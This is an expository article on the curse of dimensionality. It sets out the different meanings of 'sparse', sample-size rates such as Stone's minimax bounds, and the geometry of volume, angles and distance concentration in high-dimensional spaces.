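# The curse of dimensionality: sparse data and the structure of high-dimensional spaces

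## What "sparse" can mean in a space of many dimensions

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the number of samples or trials needed to cover a space as its number of dimensions increases. The American mathematician Richard Bellman named it in the 1950s, while working out how to compute good decisions on the computers of the time. Statisticians, numerical analysts and machine-learning researchers have since adopted the phrase, which is now also associated with the claim that high-dimensional spaces are sparse. The exponential growth follows from simple arithmetic, but the claim about sparsity is much less clear, because "sparse" can describe the samples, the space, the region the data come from, or the points someone is looking for. Within a single problem, some of these can be sparse while others are not.

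### Points, data and weights

A point in a space of many dimensions is a list of numbers. Three numbers fix a place in a room. A grey picture of 27 by 35 pixels is a list of 945 brightness values, so it is one point in a space of 945 dimensions. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates needed to write down a point. A collection of such pictures forms a cloud of points in data space, where each point is one possible observation. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) base their textbook, *Mathematics of Data Science*, on this view of a dataset.

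A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A straight line has two, one for its slope and one for its height, while a large language model has billions. A complete setting of the weights is a list of numbers, so it is a point in parameter space. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples at a given setting. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training consists mostly of many small steps in the opposite direction. Pretraining is the long first round of these steps, on a large and general body of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the pretrained weights and adapts them to a narrower task.

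The number of dimensions in data space has little to do with the number in parameter space. A model for 945-pixel pictures can have a thousand weights or a billion, so knowing how pictures fill data space is not enough to work out how the good weight settings fill parameter space.

### Bellman's grids

Bellman worked on decisions made in stages. The preface to his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, excerpted on MacTutor's page *Richard Bellman's Books*, starts with a system whose state is a list of numbers, such as positions and momenta for a physical system or stockpiles and production capacities for an economy. Somebody chooses an action, the state changes, and the next choice follows. John Danskin's review of the book, on the same page, describes a common military problem from around 1950, how to divide bombers among the successive strikes of a campaign. Planning every strike in advance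 means searching over all the sequences of allocations. Dynamic programming instead works backwards. It computes the best achievable result from every state with one stage left, uses those results to find the best result from every state with two stages left, and continues back to the start.

In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) use a table with one entry for each point on a grid. With M values for each of N state variables, the grid has M^N points. At a hundred values per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and three need a million, which they considered too many for the machines they had. In *Bigger Computers and Better Mathematicians*, Bellman (1964) reported that the IBM 7090 had a rapid-access storage of 32,000, and that raising it to 1,000,000 would have cost about three million dollars per computer. At a hundred values per variable,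 that increase would have allowed three variables instead of two.

In the lecture notes *The Curse of Dimensionality*, Ellis (2024) quotes the sentence the term comes from: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'." Ellis dates the preface containing it to a 1956 technical report. Later writers usually cite the 1957 book or *Adaptive Control Processes*, in which Bellman (1961) took the same methods further into control theory.

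Donoho's (2000) *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* gives a slightly different account of the term's origin, in which the curse applies to optimizing a function by evaluating it at every point of a grid. With a spacing of one tenth, the grid has 10^10 points in ten dimensions and 10^20 in twenty, and dynamic programming is the way to avoid this search. The two accounts are compatible because dynamic programming removes the exponential growth of computation with the number of stages but not with the number of state variables. In both accounts, Bellman's term refers to the procedure of visiting every point of a grid.

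Bellman and Dreyfus then proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the grid values, trading extra computing time "for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". In five variables, the grid needs 10^10 numbers, while a polynomial of degree five needs only 252 coefficients. The saving comes from assuming that a low-degree polynomial describes the function well enough, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine how much memory is needed. Their numerical test covers only a one-dimensional problem and does not show that the method works in five dimensions.

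*Curse of dimension*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, follows modern usage in reserving the term for problems where the computation needed by even the best algorithm grows exponentially with dimension. It lists global optimization and numerical integration, but not convex optimization, where the function is bowl-shaped and every downhill path leads to the minimum.

### A thousand points in a cube

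Suppose 1,000 points are scattered in a cube with sides of length 1, and each side is cut into ten equal slices. In one dimension, the cube is a line segment with ten cells, which hold 100 points each on average. In three dimensions, there are 1,000 cells, which hold one point each on average. In ten dimensions, there are 10 billion cells, and the points can occupy at most 1,000 of them, or one in ten million, however they are arranged.

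| Dimensions | Cells, ten slices per side | Points per cell | Cells, two slices per side | Points per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 | 1,024 | about 1 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^-17 | about 1 million | about 0.001 |

Every row of the table has 1,000 points, and only the number of cells changes. The right-hand columns repeat the count with each side cut in half. Ten dimensions then give 1,024 cells, and if the points fall uniformly at random, about 38 percent of those cells stay empty, compared with 37 percent in three dimensions with ten slices per side. So the same 1,000 points in a ten-dimensional cube are extremely sparse with ten slices per side, but with two they fill the cells about as well as the three-dimensional sample does with ten.

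The unit cube has volume 1 in every dimension, but the number of small cells of a fixed width that fit inside it grows exponentially with the dimension. It is therefore slightly misleading to attribute the curse to an "exponential increase in volume", as Bandeira and colleagues and many others do. Their own example illustrates the growth in the number of cells: 100 points, spaced 0.01 apart, cover the unit interval, and the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10^10 points.

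Coarser cells reduce sparsity only to a limited extent. Donoho notes that datasets with more measurements per case than cases are now "the generic case", with many genes and few patients as the standard example. If a study of 100 patients records only whether each of 1,000 genes has high or low activity, there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible cells, and the patients occupy at most 100 of them. Any grid that uses all the coordinates will therefore be mostly empty, and a learning method that works on such data must do something other than look up the nearest filled cell. The next section covers how fast the number of samples needed grows under stated assumptions, including proven minimax rates.

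### Four claims that share the word

Textbooks say that high-dimensional spaces are "inherently sparse", which can mean any of four things: samples leave most cells empty, the space itself is empty, the data occupy a small part of the space, or points with some wanted property are rare. A "sparse vector", meaning a list of numbers that are mostly zeros, is a separate technical term.

Sample sparsity, the condition in the table, means that the samples leave most cells empty. It depends on the number of samples and the resolution, so it is not an inherent property of the space. If the ten-dimensional cube held a trillion points, each of its 10 billion cells would contain a hundred on average.

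People who call a high-dimensional space empty usually mean that a particular region, often a ball around the center, holds very little of a particular probability distribution. This is true of the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, whose probability is concentrated in a shell further out because of the geometry of volume and distance. The space itself is hard to call empty, since every list of ten numbers between 0 and 1 is a point of the cube, and each of the 10 billion cells has the same volume whether or not it contains a sample. A claim that the space is empty therefore can't be checked until someone names the distribution and the region.

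A reference distribution is the probability distribution relative to which we use words like "rare", "dense" and "most". People usually assume a uniform distribution over the cube without saying so, and it is often a poor choice.

Real data are rarely spread evenly across the space of their coordinates. If every pixel of a picture took a random brightness, the result would nearly always be grey static, so photographs occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible pictures, measured uniformly over pixel values. Suppose instead that 1,000 points lie evenly along the main diagonal of the ten-dimensional cube, from the corner where every coordinate is 0 to the corner where every coordinate is 1. The diagonal runs through ten of the 10 billion cells, and each of those ten holds a hundred points, as in the one-dimensional row of the table. The sample is dense along the diagonal, even though nearly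 all the cube's cells are empty. The ambient dimension is ten, but the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to say where along the data a point lies, is one.

Counting empty cells cannot distinguish points on the diagonal from a thin uniform scatter, but drawing more samples can. Uniform samples slowly fill the empty cells, while points on the diagonal stay in the same ten cells. The fraction of cells that the diagonal passes through also depends on the resolution. It is one in a billion with ten slices per side and two in 1,024 with two slices per side. Because a line has no volume, "a small part of the space" has a definite size only for a given cell size.

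"Sparse" can also mean that points with a wanted property are rare. This sense has the least connection to the number of dimensions, because the effect of adding dimensions depends on the property. If a point is drawn uniformly from the unit cube, its first coordinate has a 50 percent chance of exceeding one half in any dimension. The chance that every coordinate exceeds one half is 1 in 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 1 in 10^30 in a hundred. The chance that the average of the coordinates lies between 0.4 and 0.6 rises from 20 percent in one dimension to 72 percent in ten and more than 99.9 percent in a hundred, because the deviations of many independent coordinates tend to cancel.

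How rare a property is depends on both the property and the distribution the points are drawn from. A point drawn at random from the whole cube is unlikely to have every coordinate above one half. But if we start at the point whose coordinates are all 0.7 and move each coordinate by at most 0.1, every point we can reach has this property. Searching near a point that already works, as fine-tuning does, therefore has different odds of success from searching the whole space.

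Yet writers often apply the grid count to parameter space without specifying a property or a distribution. One example is a web tutorial called *The Curse of Dimensionality*, the same title as Ellis's notes. It allows each parameter ten values, so two parameters have 100 combinations and ten have 10 billion. A function with one parameter for each of the 945 pixels of a small picture has 10^945 settings, and the tutorial concludes that nobody could ever try "even a tiny fraction of all possible parameter values". That is true, but the count doesn't show how many of the settings would work. An earlier example in the tutorial gives a reason to expect more than one. A random search for a line through some stock prices found a slope of 0.00015 and a shift of 58, against true values of 0.00013 and 70, and the line was still close because the lower shift made up for the steeper slope. Where parameters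 can compensate for one another like this, acceptable settings form a band through parameter space rather than occupying a single cell.

Ellis makes a related comparison between the number of observations and the number of possible settings. Under a rule of thumb of sixteen observations per variable, a learner with sixteen binary variables gets 256 observations, while the variables have 65,536 possible settings. Ellis takes this ratio of 1 to 256 to mean that the data under-determine the learner. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it, because a single observation can rule out many settings at once. In the best case, each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining settings, so sixteen answers are enough to single out one setting among 65,536.

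The count is a better guide when the target is a single small spot. MLweb's *The curse of dimensionality*, another teaching page, considers searching for the lowest point of a non-convex function, to within a given precision, by evaluating the function at many sampled points and keeping the best. The samples then have to lie closer together than the precision, and the page gives a practical limit of five or six dimensions. Someone training a neural network usually needs only a setting whose loss is low enough. The number of random draws needed to find one depends on the solution density, the probability that a draw meets the target. If one draw in a hundred succeeds, the search takes a hundred draws on average, regardless of the number of dimensions.

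## How many samples it takes to cover a space

Learning a function from examples is usually harder than searching for one good point, which can stop at the first success. An example gives little information about the function's values far away, so someone who knows only that the function varies smoothly needs examples near every place where they want a prediction. The number of such places grows exponentially with the dimension.

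### Covering numbers and neighbourhoods

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls or cells of a given size that together cover it. For the unit cube in d dimensions and cells of width ε, it is (1/ε)^d, or 10^d when ε is 0.1. Fewer cells cannot cover the cube, because each has volume ε^d and their volumes must add up to at least 1.

The number needed grows in the same way for balls. Covering a ball of radius R takes at least (R/r)^d smaller balls of radius r, again by comparing volumes. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (Goyal and Póczos, 2026) includes a short proof that (3R/r)^d are always enough. The proof starts with a set of points in the large ball that are all more than r apart, with no room for another. Every point of the large ball is within r of a point in this set, since otherwise there would be room to add it, so balls of radius r around these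 points cover the large ball. Balls of radius r/2 around the same points don't overlap and fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2, so comparing volumes gives at most (2R/r + 1)^d points, which is no more than (3R/r)^d. If the large ball is ten times as wide as the small ones, the covering number is therefore between 10^d and 30^d.

A covering number depends only on the set and the cell size, not on any samples. For example, covering the diagonal of the unit cube takes ten cells of width one tenth in any number of dimensions.

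Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, quotes a calculation of how many well-separated points fit on the surface of a ball of radius 1: about 10^10 in 30 dimensions and 10^20 in 65. Chen uses these numbers to explain why an older statistical test fails to detect that one group of observations is more spread out than another. When there are many dimensions, the more variable group forms a shell around the other but has far too few members to fill it, so many of them have their nearest neighbours in the inner group. Chen uses "sparse" here to describe how little of the shell's large space a finite sample covers.

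Many simple methods predict the value at a point by averaging nearby examples. Suppose the inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, and we want to average over a box that holds 10 percent of them. In one dimension, the box is an interval of length 0.1. In ten dimensions, it is a sub-cube with sides of length 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, so it spans 79 percent of the range of every coordinate. In a hundred dimensions, the sides are about 0.98 long. Teaching slides titled *The Curse of Dimensionality* conclude that a region with a fixed share of the data is "no longer local" in high dimensions. A sub-cube with sides of 0.1 would be local, but in ten dimensions it would almost always be empty, even with a million examples.

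### Stone's rate

The best box width is a compromise between a box that is too wide and one that is too empty. Suppose a statistician wants to recover an unknown function f from n examples, each a random d-dimensional input x and a noisy value of f(x). In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, Stone (1980) showed that if f has s derivatives, the smallest achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(-s/(2s+d)). More exactly, the smoothness condition is that near the target point, f differs from a polynomial of degree below s by at most a constant times the distance from that point to the power s.

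Stone's method attains the rate by fitting a polynomial by least squares to the examples within a small radius of the target, with the radius shrinking like n^(-1/(2s+d)). Stone also proves that no method can attain a faster rate for all the functions in the class at once. Statisticians call this a minimax rate because it describes the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over the class.

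The 1980 theorem is about the error at one fixed point. *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) shows that the same exponent applies to the average error over a region. For the largest error in the region, n/log n replaces n, which makes little difference.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, turn the rate around to ask how many samples an error of ε requires. The answer, ignoring constants, is ε^(-(2s+d)/s). For an error of 0.1, this gives:

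| Dimensions | Samples, one derivative (s = 1) | Samples, two derivatives (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^3 | about 300 |
| 4 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 10^102 | 10^52 |

Donoho says that reaching an error of 0.1 takes "trillions of samples" for functions with a bounded slope. He does not name a dimension, but the figure fits the entry for ten dimensions.

The formula is the product of (1/ε)^(d/s), the number of cells, and 1/ε², the number of samples per cell. For an error of ε = 0.1, we need 10^d cells with one derivative, because a function with a slope of at most 1 changes by about 0.1 across a cell of width 0.1. With two derivatives, we can fit a sloping plane in each cell, which leaves an error of about the width squared. The cells can then be about 0.32 wide, so we need far fewer to cover the cube. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging a hundred samples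 in each cell reduces it to 0.1.

The dimension appears only in the number of cells. Without noise, one sample per cell is enough, and the total for s = 1 falls to (1/ε)^d. Donoho gives this order of growth for approximating, minimizing or integrating a function on a grid when only a bound on its slope is known.

Ignoring constants can matter a lot. If s equals d, the exponent is 3, so the formula gives a thousand samples for an error of 0.1 in any dimension. But in ten dimensions Stone's method would fit a polynomial of degree nine in ten variables, which has 92,378 coefficients, and a thousand samples can't determine them. The exponents are useful for predicting how the error shrinks for a fixed s and d, but much less reliable for estimating the actual number of samples when both are large.

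### Why no method does better

The lower bound is easiest to see without noise. If we cut the cube into 2n equal cells, the n samples leave at least half of them empty. One function is zero everywhere, and another is zero except for a smooth bump inside one of the empty cells. Both are zero at every sample, so any method gives the same answer for both. At the top of the bump, that answer is wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of the functions.

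Smoothness limits the bump's height. If its slope is bounded, the bump can rise by only about the width of the cell, and if it has s bounded derivatives, its height is at most about the width to the power s. The cells are about n^(-1/d) wide, so the error can't shrink faster than n^(-s/d).

With noise, the bump can go undetected even if its cell contains samples. Take s = 1, ten dimensions and 10^12 samples. In Stone's construction, the bump is about 0.1 wide and 0.1 high. It occupies a ten-billionth of the cube, so about a hundred samples land on it. If each has noise of size 1, their average is off by about 0.1, which is as large as the bump's height.

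Stone makes this precise by assigning equal prior probability to the functions with and without the bump. Because the bump gets smaller as n grows, any rule for deciding between them errs with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. A more accurate estimator can't exist, because checking whether its estimate at the center is above or below half the bump's height would give a better rule.

With about a hundred samples in every cell of that size, the data are no longer sparse, yet the guaranteed error is still about 0.1. Samples in one cell give no information about a bump in another, so each cell needs enough samples of its own.

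### The four premises

The lower bound depends on four assumptions: the goal is to estimate f at individual points, f is known only to be smooth, the inputs spread over all d dimensions, and performance is judged on the worst function in the class.

Stone's rate is the same whether the goal is accuracy everywhere or at a single point. Random inputs rarely land near that point, and examples further away don't help much. If the statistician could choose the inputs, a hundred measurements at the point would reduce the error to 0.1 in any number of dimensions.

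If we know only that a function is smooth, it could have a bump in any cell, whatever it does in the others. Knowing more about the function can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. A linear function of a hundred variables has only 101 coefficients, and with noise of size 1, about 10,000 samples are enough to predict its values with a typical error of 0.1, compared with 10^102 samples for the same accuracy in the table above.

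A table in Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* is the best-known illustration of how many samples it takes to estimate a probability density without assuming its form. The method is kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on every sample and adds up the humps. Silverman took the standard bell curve in d dimensions as the true density and calculated how many samples are needed for the squared error at its center to average less than a tenth of the squared true value. This target is lenient, since it allows a typical error of about 32 percent. A chapter on kernel estimation titled *The Curse of Dimensionality* has a similar table, based on the convergence rate alone, which lists the sample sizes needed to match the accuracy of 100 samples in one dimension.

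| Dimensions | Silverman's sample size | Sample size from the rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 19 | 251 |
| 3 | 67 | 631 |
| 5 | 768 | 3,981 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 63,096 |

In the right-hand column, each added dimension multiplies the sample size by about 2.5. Silverman's numbers grow faster, by a factor of three to five per dimension, and reach 842,000 in ten dimensions. His calculation includes the constants that the rate leaves out.

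The kernel method needs this many samples because it makes no use of the density's shape. The density itself is not a worst case, since the bell curve is about as well-behaved as a density can be. Someone who knew that the density was a bell curve would need to estimate only 65 numbers in ten dimensions (ten means and 55 variances and covariances), and a few hundred samples would meet Silverman's target.

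Stone's theorem assumes that the probability density of the inputs stays between two positive constants near the target point. A bump of width h there then contains a share of the samples proportional to h^d. If the inputs lay along a curve through the target point, the share would be proportional to h, because the curve's dimension, which is one, would replace d. The section on real data covers this case.

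Because the lower bound is for the worst case, one hard function is enough to establish it, even if such functions rarely arise in practice.

The theorem's condition on the inputs guarantees that samples fall in every part of the region around the target, roughly in proportion to volume, and none of its other premises implies that the space is empty. Stone adds that the rate would probably be unachievable if the density of the inputs dropped to zero at the target, so an empty region would make estimation worse than the theorem predicts.

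### Averages need no covering

Some problems require only a function's average over the whole cube, not its value at any particular point. The Monte Carlo method estimates this average by drawing n points independently at random and averaging the function's values there. Let σ be the standard deviation of the function's values across the cube. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of n values has variance nσ² and their average has variance σ²/n. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is therefore σ/√n.

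This formula doesn't contain d. Reaching an error of ε takes (σ/ε)² samples, which matches the samples-per-cell factor in Stone's count, without the factor for the number of cells.

With 10,000 points in a cube of 1,000 dimensions, the standard error of the estimated average is 1 percent of σ. Chebyshev's inequality, which Bandeira and colleagues derive in their textbook, limits the chance that a random quantity lands far from its mean. Here it implies that the estimate misses by more than 5 percent of σ at most 4 percent of the time. The estimate is this accurate even though the points cover almost none of the cube. Even if we only cut each side in half, the points occupy at most one in 10^297 of the cells.

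Donoho's count of (1/ε)^D grid evaluations for integration, where D is the dimension, may seem to contradict this. The grid count applies when the points are fixed in advance. Given any fixed set of points, we can construct a function that is zero at all of them and rises in between, for instance the distance to the nearest point. Averaging its values at those points gives zero, but its true average is positive. Against random points this construction fails, because the function has to be chosen before the draw. In exchange, the Monte Carlo guarantee holds only with high probability. So giving up on local values is not quite enough to escape the curse in the worst case, and the randomness of the draws matters too. (Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use carefully placed points, come up in the section on what a function depends on.)

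σ can also grow with the dimension. Suppose a function of a hundred variables equals 2^100 when every coordinate is above one half and zero otherwise. Its average over the cube is 1, but only about one point in 10^30 has a nonzero value, so 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all return zero, giving an estimate of zero. The error formula still holds, because σ is about 10^15 and the standard error for 10,000 draws is 1 percent of that, or about ten trillion. Monte Carlo averaging works well in many dimensions when the function's average depends on its typical values rather than on a rare region that the draws are likely to miss.

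### Replacing the worst case with a prior

A bump hidden in the noise is a legitimate function, but perhaps not one that anybody needs to learn. Goyal and Póczos examine what happens when a method is scored by its average error over the problems it is likely to face. They study learning a probability distribution from n samples, as an image generator does when it learns from example pictures to produce new ones. Stone's 1980 theorem also covers a version of this task and gives the same rate for estimating a density at a point.

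Goyal and Póczos argue that the existing worst-case bounds are much too pessimistic for images, even after accounting for the fact that photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. They take 19 dimensions, a low published estimate for the ImageNet collection of photographs, and assume two derivatives. The error then shrinks like n^(-2/23), so reducing it tenfold takes more than 10^11 times as many samples. They also combine published measurements on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, and infer that a standard image-quality score improves roughly like n^(-0.54). The comparison is loose because that score is not the distance used in the theorems, but 0.54 is about six times 2/23, and the choice of score seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

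In their alternative, a prior assigns a probability to each distribution the learner might encounter. They expect a realistic prior to have clusters. For example, distributions of dog pictures might form one cluster and distributions of cat pictures another, with smaller clusters inside them for individual breeds. A distribution of dog pictures in which one specific pixel is always black should receive almost no probability.

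They measure this clustering with a "sparse dimension", k. A prior has sparse dimension k if, for some constant c, every set of distributions contains a subset that holds at least a fraction ε of the set's probability and is at most c·ε^(1/k) times as wide. If c is 1 and k is 2, some subset with 1 percent of the probability is at most a tenth as wide as the whole set. If k is 10, still with c at 1, the limit is 63 percent. A uniform distribution over a ten-dimensional cube gives the same figure, since a sub-cube with 1 percent of the volume has sides 63 percent as long. The sparse dimension applies the neighbourhood calculation to the space of possible problems, where each point is a distribution. "Sparse" here means that a few small regions hold most of the probability.

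For priors with sparse dimension k, Goyal and Póczos prove that no method can guarantee an average error below the order of √(k/n) from n samples, and that some method achieves √(k log n/n). They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The upper bound requires a limit on how much the possible distributions can differ in the probability they assign to any outcome. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 times k samples, or 10,000 when k is 100.

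The improvement comes from assuming that small bumps in the density are improbable, and averaging over problems would not achieve it alone. Worst-case proofs for this task use a huge family of densities that differ only by these bumps. Goyal and Póczos show that a prior with equal probability on every member of such a family has no finite sparse dimension. The average error under that prior shrinks as slowly as the worst-case error, because the samples can't identify which bumps are present. Goyal and Póczos also assume that the learner knows the prior exactly, which weakens the premise that nobody knows anything beyond smoothness.

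It is an open question whether real problems satisfy the assumption. The paper argues for clustered priors from intuition about pictures of animals and does not estimate k for a real collection of images. Its most realistic worked example is the distribution of dark matter in three-dimensional space, which has a sparse dimension of about 1.2 over a certain range of distances.

The value of k can also grow with d. For bell curves in d dimensions with an unknown center, k is at most d. The error is then about √(d/n), so doubling the dimension doubles the number of samples needed, far slower than exponential growth. The paper's general argument gives a bound in which the exponent of n no longer depends on the dimension, but for a related family of bell curves, the bound applies only once n is larger than about e^√d. That is 22,000 samples in a hundred dimensions and 10^43 in ten thousand. A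 direct calculation avoids this requirement for bell curves, but there may be no such calculation for less familiar distributions.

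## Volume, angles and distances in many dimensions

We can calculate exactly how much of a high-dimensional cube, ball or Gaussian distribution lies near its center. This is a separate question from how many samples it takes to cover the space. These three are the usual examples behind the claim that high-dimensional space is empty.

### Where the volume lies

The largest ball that fits inside a cube with sides of length 1 has radius one half. It fills 79 percent of the cube in two dimensions and 52 percent in three. In d dimensions, its volume is π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1) times (1/2)^d, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For d = 10 this is π^5/120 divided by 1,024, or 0.25 percent of the cube. In the lecture notes *Curse of Dimensionality*, Koski converts these volumes into sample sizes. If we draw points uniformly at random from the cube, we need about 402 points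 in ten dimensions, and 40.6 million in twenty, for one to land inside the ball on average.

A point is inside the ball if the squared deviations of its coordinates from one half add up to at most 0.25. Each squared deviation averages 1/12, so ten of them add up to 0.83 on average, and a random point is inside the ball only if most of its coordinates are close to one half. The typical distance from the center is √(d/12), which is 0.9 in ten dimensions and 2.9 in a hundred, while the ball's radius is always 0.5.

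Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is far from its center, which Bandeira and colleagues describe as being in the corners. But a typical point is as far from the nearest corner as it is from the center. In each coordinate, the distance to the nearer end of the range and the distance to the middle both vary uniformly between 0 and one half, so the typical distance is √(d/12) in both cases.

In many dimensions, a ball has most of its volume near its surface. Shrinking a shape by 1 percent in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99^d in d dimensions. This removes about 3 percent of the volume in three dimensions and 99.996 percent in 1,000 dimensions, so almost all of a 1,000-dimensional ball lies in the outer 1 percent of its radius. More generally, Bandeira and colleagues show that an outer layer with a thickness of t/d times the radius holds about 1 − e^(−t) of the volume, which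 is 63 percent for t = 1 and 99.3 percent for t = 5.

If points are distributed uniformly in a ball, their expected density is the same in the interior as in the outer layer. A small ball of a given size is equally likely to contain a point wherever we place it inside the larger one. The outer layer gets nearly all the points because it has nearly all the volume.

### The Gaussian shell

The statisticians David Scott and James Thompson called a similar effect in the Gaussian distribution the "empty space phenomenon". In the standard Gaussian, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of the probability that lies within a distance of 1 from the center falls from 68 percent in one dimension to only 0.02 percent in ten.

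| Dimensions | Cube: share inside the inscribed ball | Gaussian: share within distance 1 | Gaussian: typical distance from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 68% | 1 |
| 2 | 79% | 39% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 52% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 16% | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 402 | 1 in 5,800 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 40.6 million | 1 in 5.8 billion | 4.5 |

Yet the probability density is highest at the center in any number of dimensions, because at distance r it is proportional to exp(−r²/2). In ten dimensions, the density at a distance of √10 is e^(−5), or 1/148, of its value at the center. But a ball of radius √10 has 100,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which more than offsets the lower density. The probability of landing at about distance r is proportional to the density times the surface area of a sphere of radius r, or r^(d−1)·exp(−r²/2). This is largest at r = √(d−1), which is 3 in ten dimensions.

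We can work out the thickness of the shell from the squared distance, which is a sum of d squares. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. The distance itself is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation that settles near 0.7 however many dimensions there are. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all points are between 29.5 and 33.8 from the center. (For the same reason, the random weight changes used in evolution strategies all have nearly the same length.)

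With a million samples in ten dimensions, the ball of radius 1 at the center contains about 172. A ball of the same size centered on the shell, at distance √10, contains about two. The density is therefore highest at the center and lower on the shell. The central ball holds a tiny share of the samples only because so many other balls of that size fit around it.

Distance from the center is one example of concentration of measure, the tendency of smooth functions of many independent coordinates to take nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose a function of a standard Gaussian point never changes by more than the distance the point moves. The probability that its value differs from its mean by more than t is then at most 2·exp(−t²/2), whatever the number of dimensions. Two random points in 1,000 dimensions are about 45 apart, so the function could differ by 45 between them, but at least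 97 percent of the time its value is within 3 of the mean. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) traces the idea to nineteenth-century physicists, who found that systems of very many particles have almost constant averages, and credits Paul Lévy with the first general theorem.

### Angles and nearly orthogonal directions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For two independent Gaussian vectors, the dot product is a sum of d terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √d. Each vector has length about √d, so the product of the lengths is about d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding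 Spaces*, derives this for any independent coordinates with mean zero and finite fourth moments. In 1,000 dimensions the typical cosine is about 0.03, so the angle is usually within about two degrees of a right angle.

Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume therefore lies near its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. Bandeira and colleagues prove that, in high dimensions, the share of a unit ball's volume that lies more than p from the equator is at most (1/p)·exp(−(d−1)p²/2). For d = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the bound is 7 percent, and the true share is about 0.2 percent. Most of the volume can be near both the equator and the surface because the slab around the equator extends to the surface.

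In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, cite a bound for vectors drawn at random. With probability at least θ, all pairs have cosines below ε if there are at most e^(ε²d/4)·√(ln(1/θ)) vectors. For θ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows about 60 billion vectors in 10,000 dimensions.

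The growth is exponential in ε²d, though, so a strict tolerance can cancel the benefit of many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the same formula gives about 18,000 vectors for a tolerance of 0.2 but only about ten for 0.1. That space contains a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, so drawing vectors at random is a poor way to find nearly perpendicular ones at the stricter tolerance.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma uses concentration to reduce the dimension of a set of points while keeping their distances nearly unchanged. We multiply each point by a matrix with k rows of independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide the result by √k. For any pair of points, the ratio of the new squared distance to the old one is an average of k squared Gaussians, so it has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k). The chance of an error above ε falls exponentially with ε²k, and N points have only about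 N²/2 pairs. With k proportional to ln(N)/ε², the errors for all pairs are therefore below ε with high probability.

In a standard version of the lemma, a million points need about 11,800 dimensions to keep all squared distances within 10 percent, whether the points originally had 20,000 or 20 billion coordinates. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on the number of points and the accuracy required. But the lemma preserves only the distances among those points, so it doesn't reduce the number of cells needed to cover the original space. It also doesn't make nearly equal distances more distinct, and an error of 10 percent may change which of two similar points is nearer.

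### When distances concentrate

Many search and classification methods look for the data point nearest to a query. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues gave a condition under which the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest. Let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point. Suppose the variance of D divided by the square of its mean tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the number of data points stays fixed. Then for any ε above zero, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest tends to 1.

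The result follows because D divided by its mean tends to 1 as the relative variance tends to zero. With a fixed number of data points, this happens for all of them together, including the nearest and the farthest, so the ratio between those two distances also tends to 1. The same argument works for a fixed power of D, which is convenient because squared distances are easier to calculate.

Distances between random points concentrate when the coordinates are independent, as they are for points drawn uniformly from the unit cube in d dimensions. Each coordinate adds 1/6 to the squared distance between two such points on average, so the points are about √(d/6) apart. The standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.24 as d grows. In 1,000 dimensions, the average distance is about 12.9, and the standard deviation is about 2 percent of that. Concentration therefore means that distances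 vary less relative to their average, even though the points get farther apart.

Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points to see how quickly this happens. With uniform data, the farthest point was on average about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Correlation between coordinates did not necessarily weaken the effect. In one test, each coordinate was a new random number plus half of the previous coordinate, and the results were almost the same as for independent coordinates.

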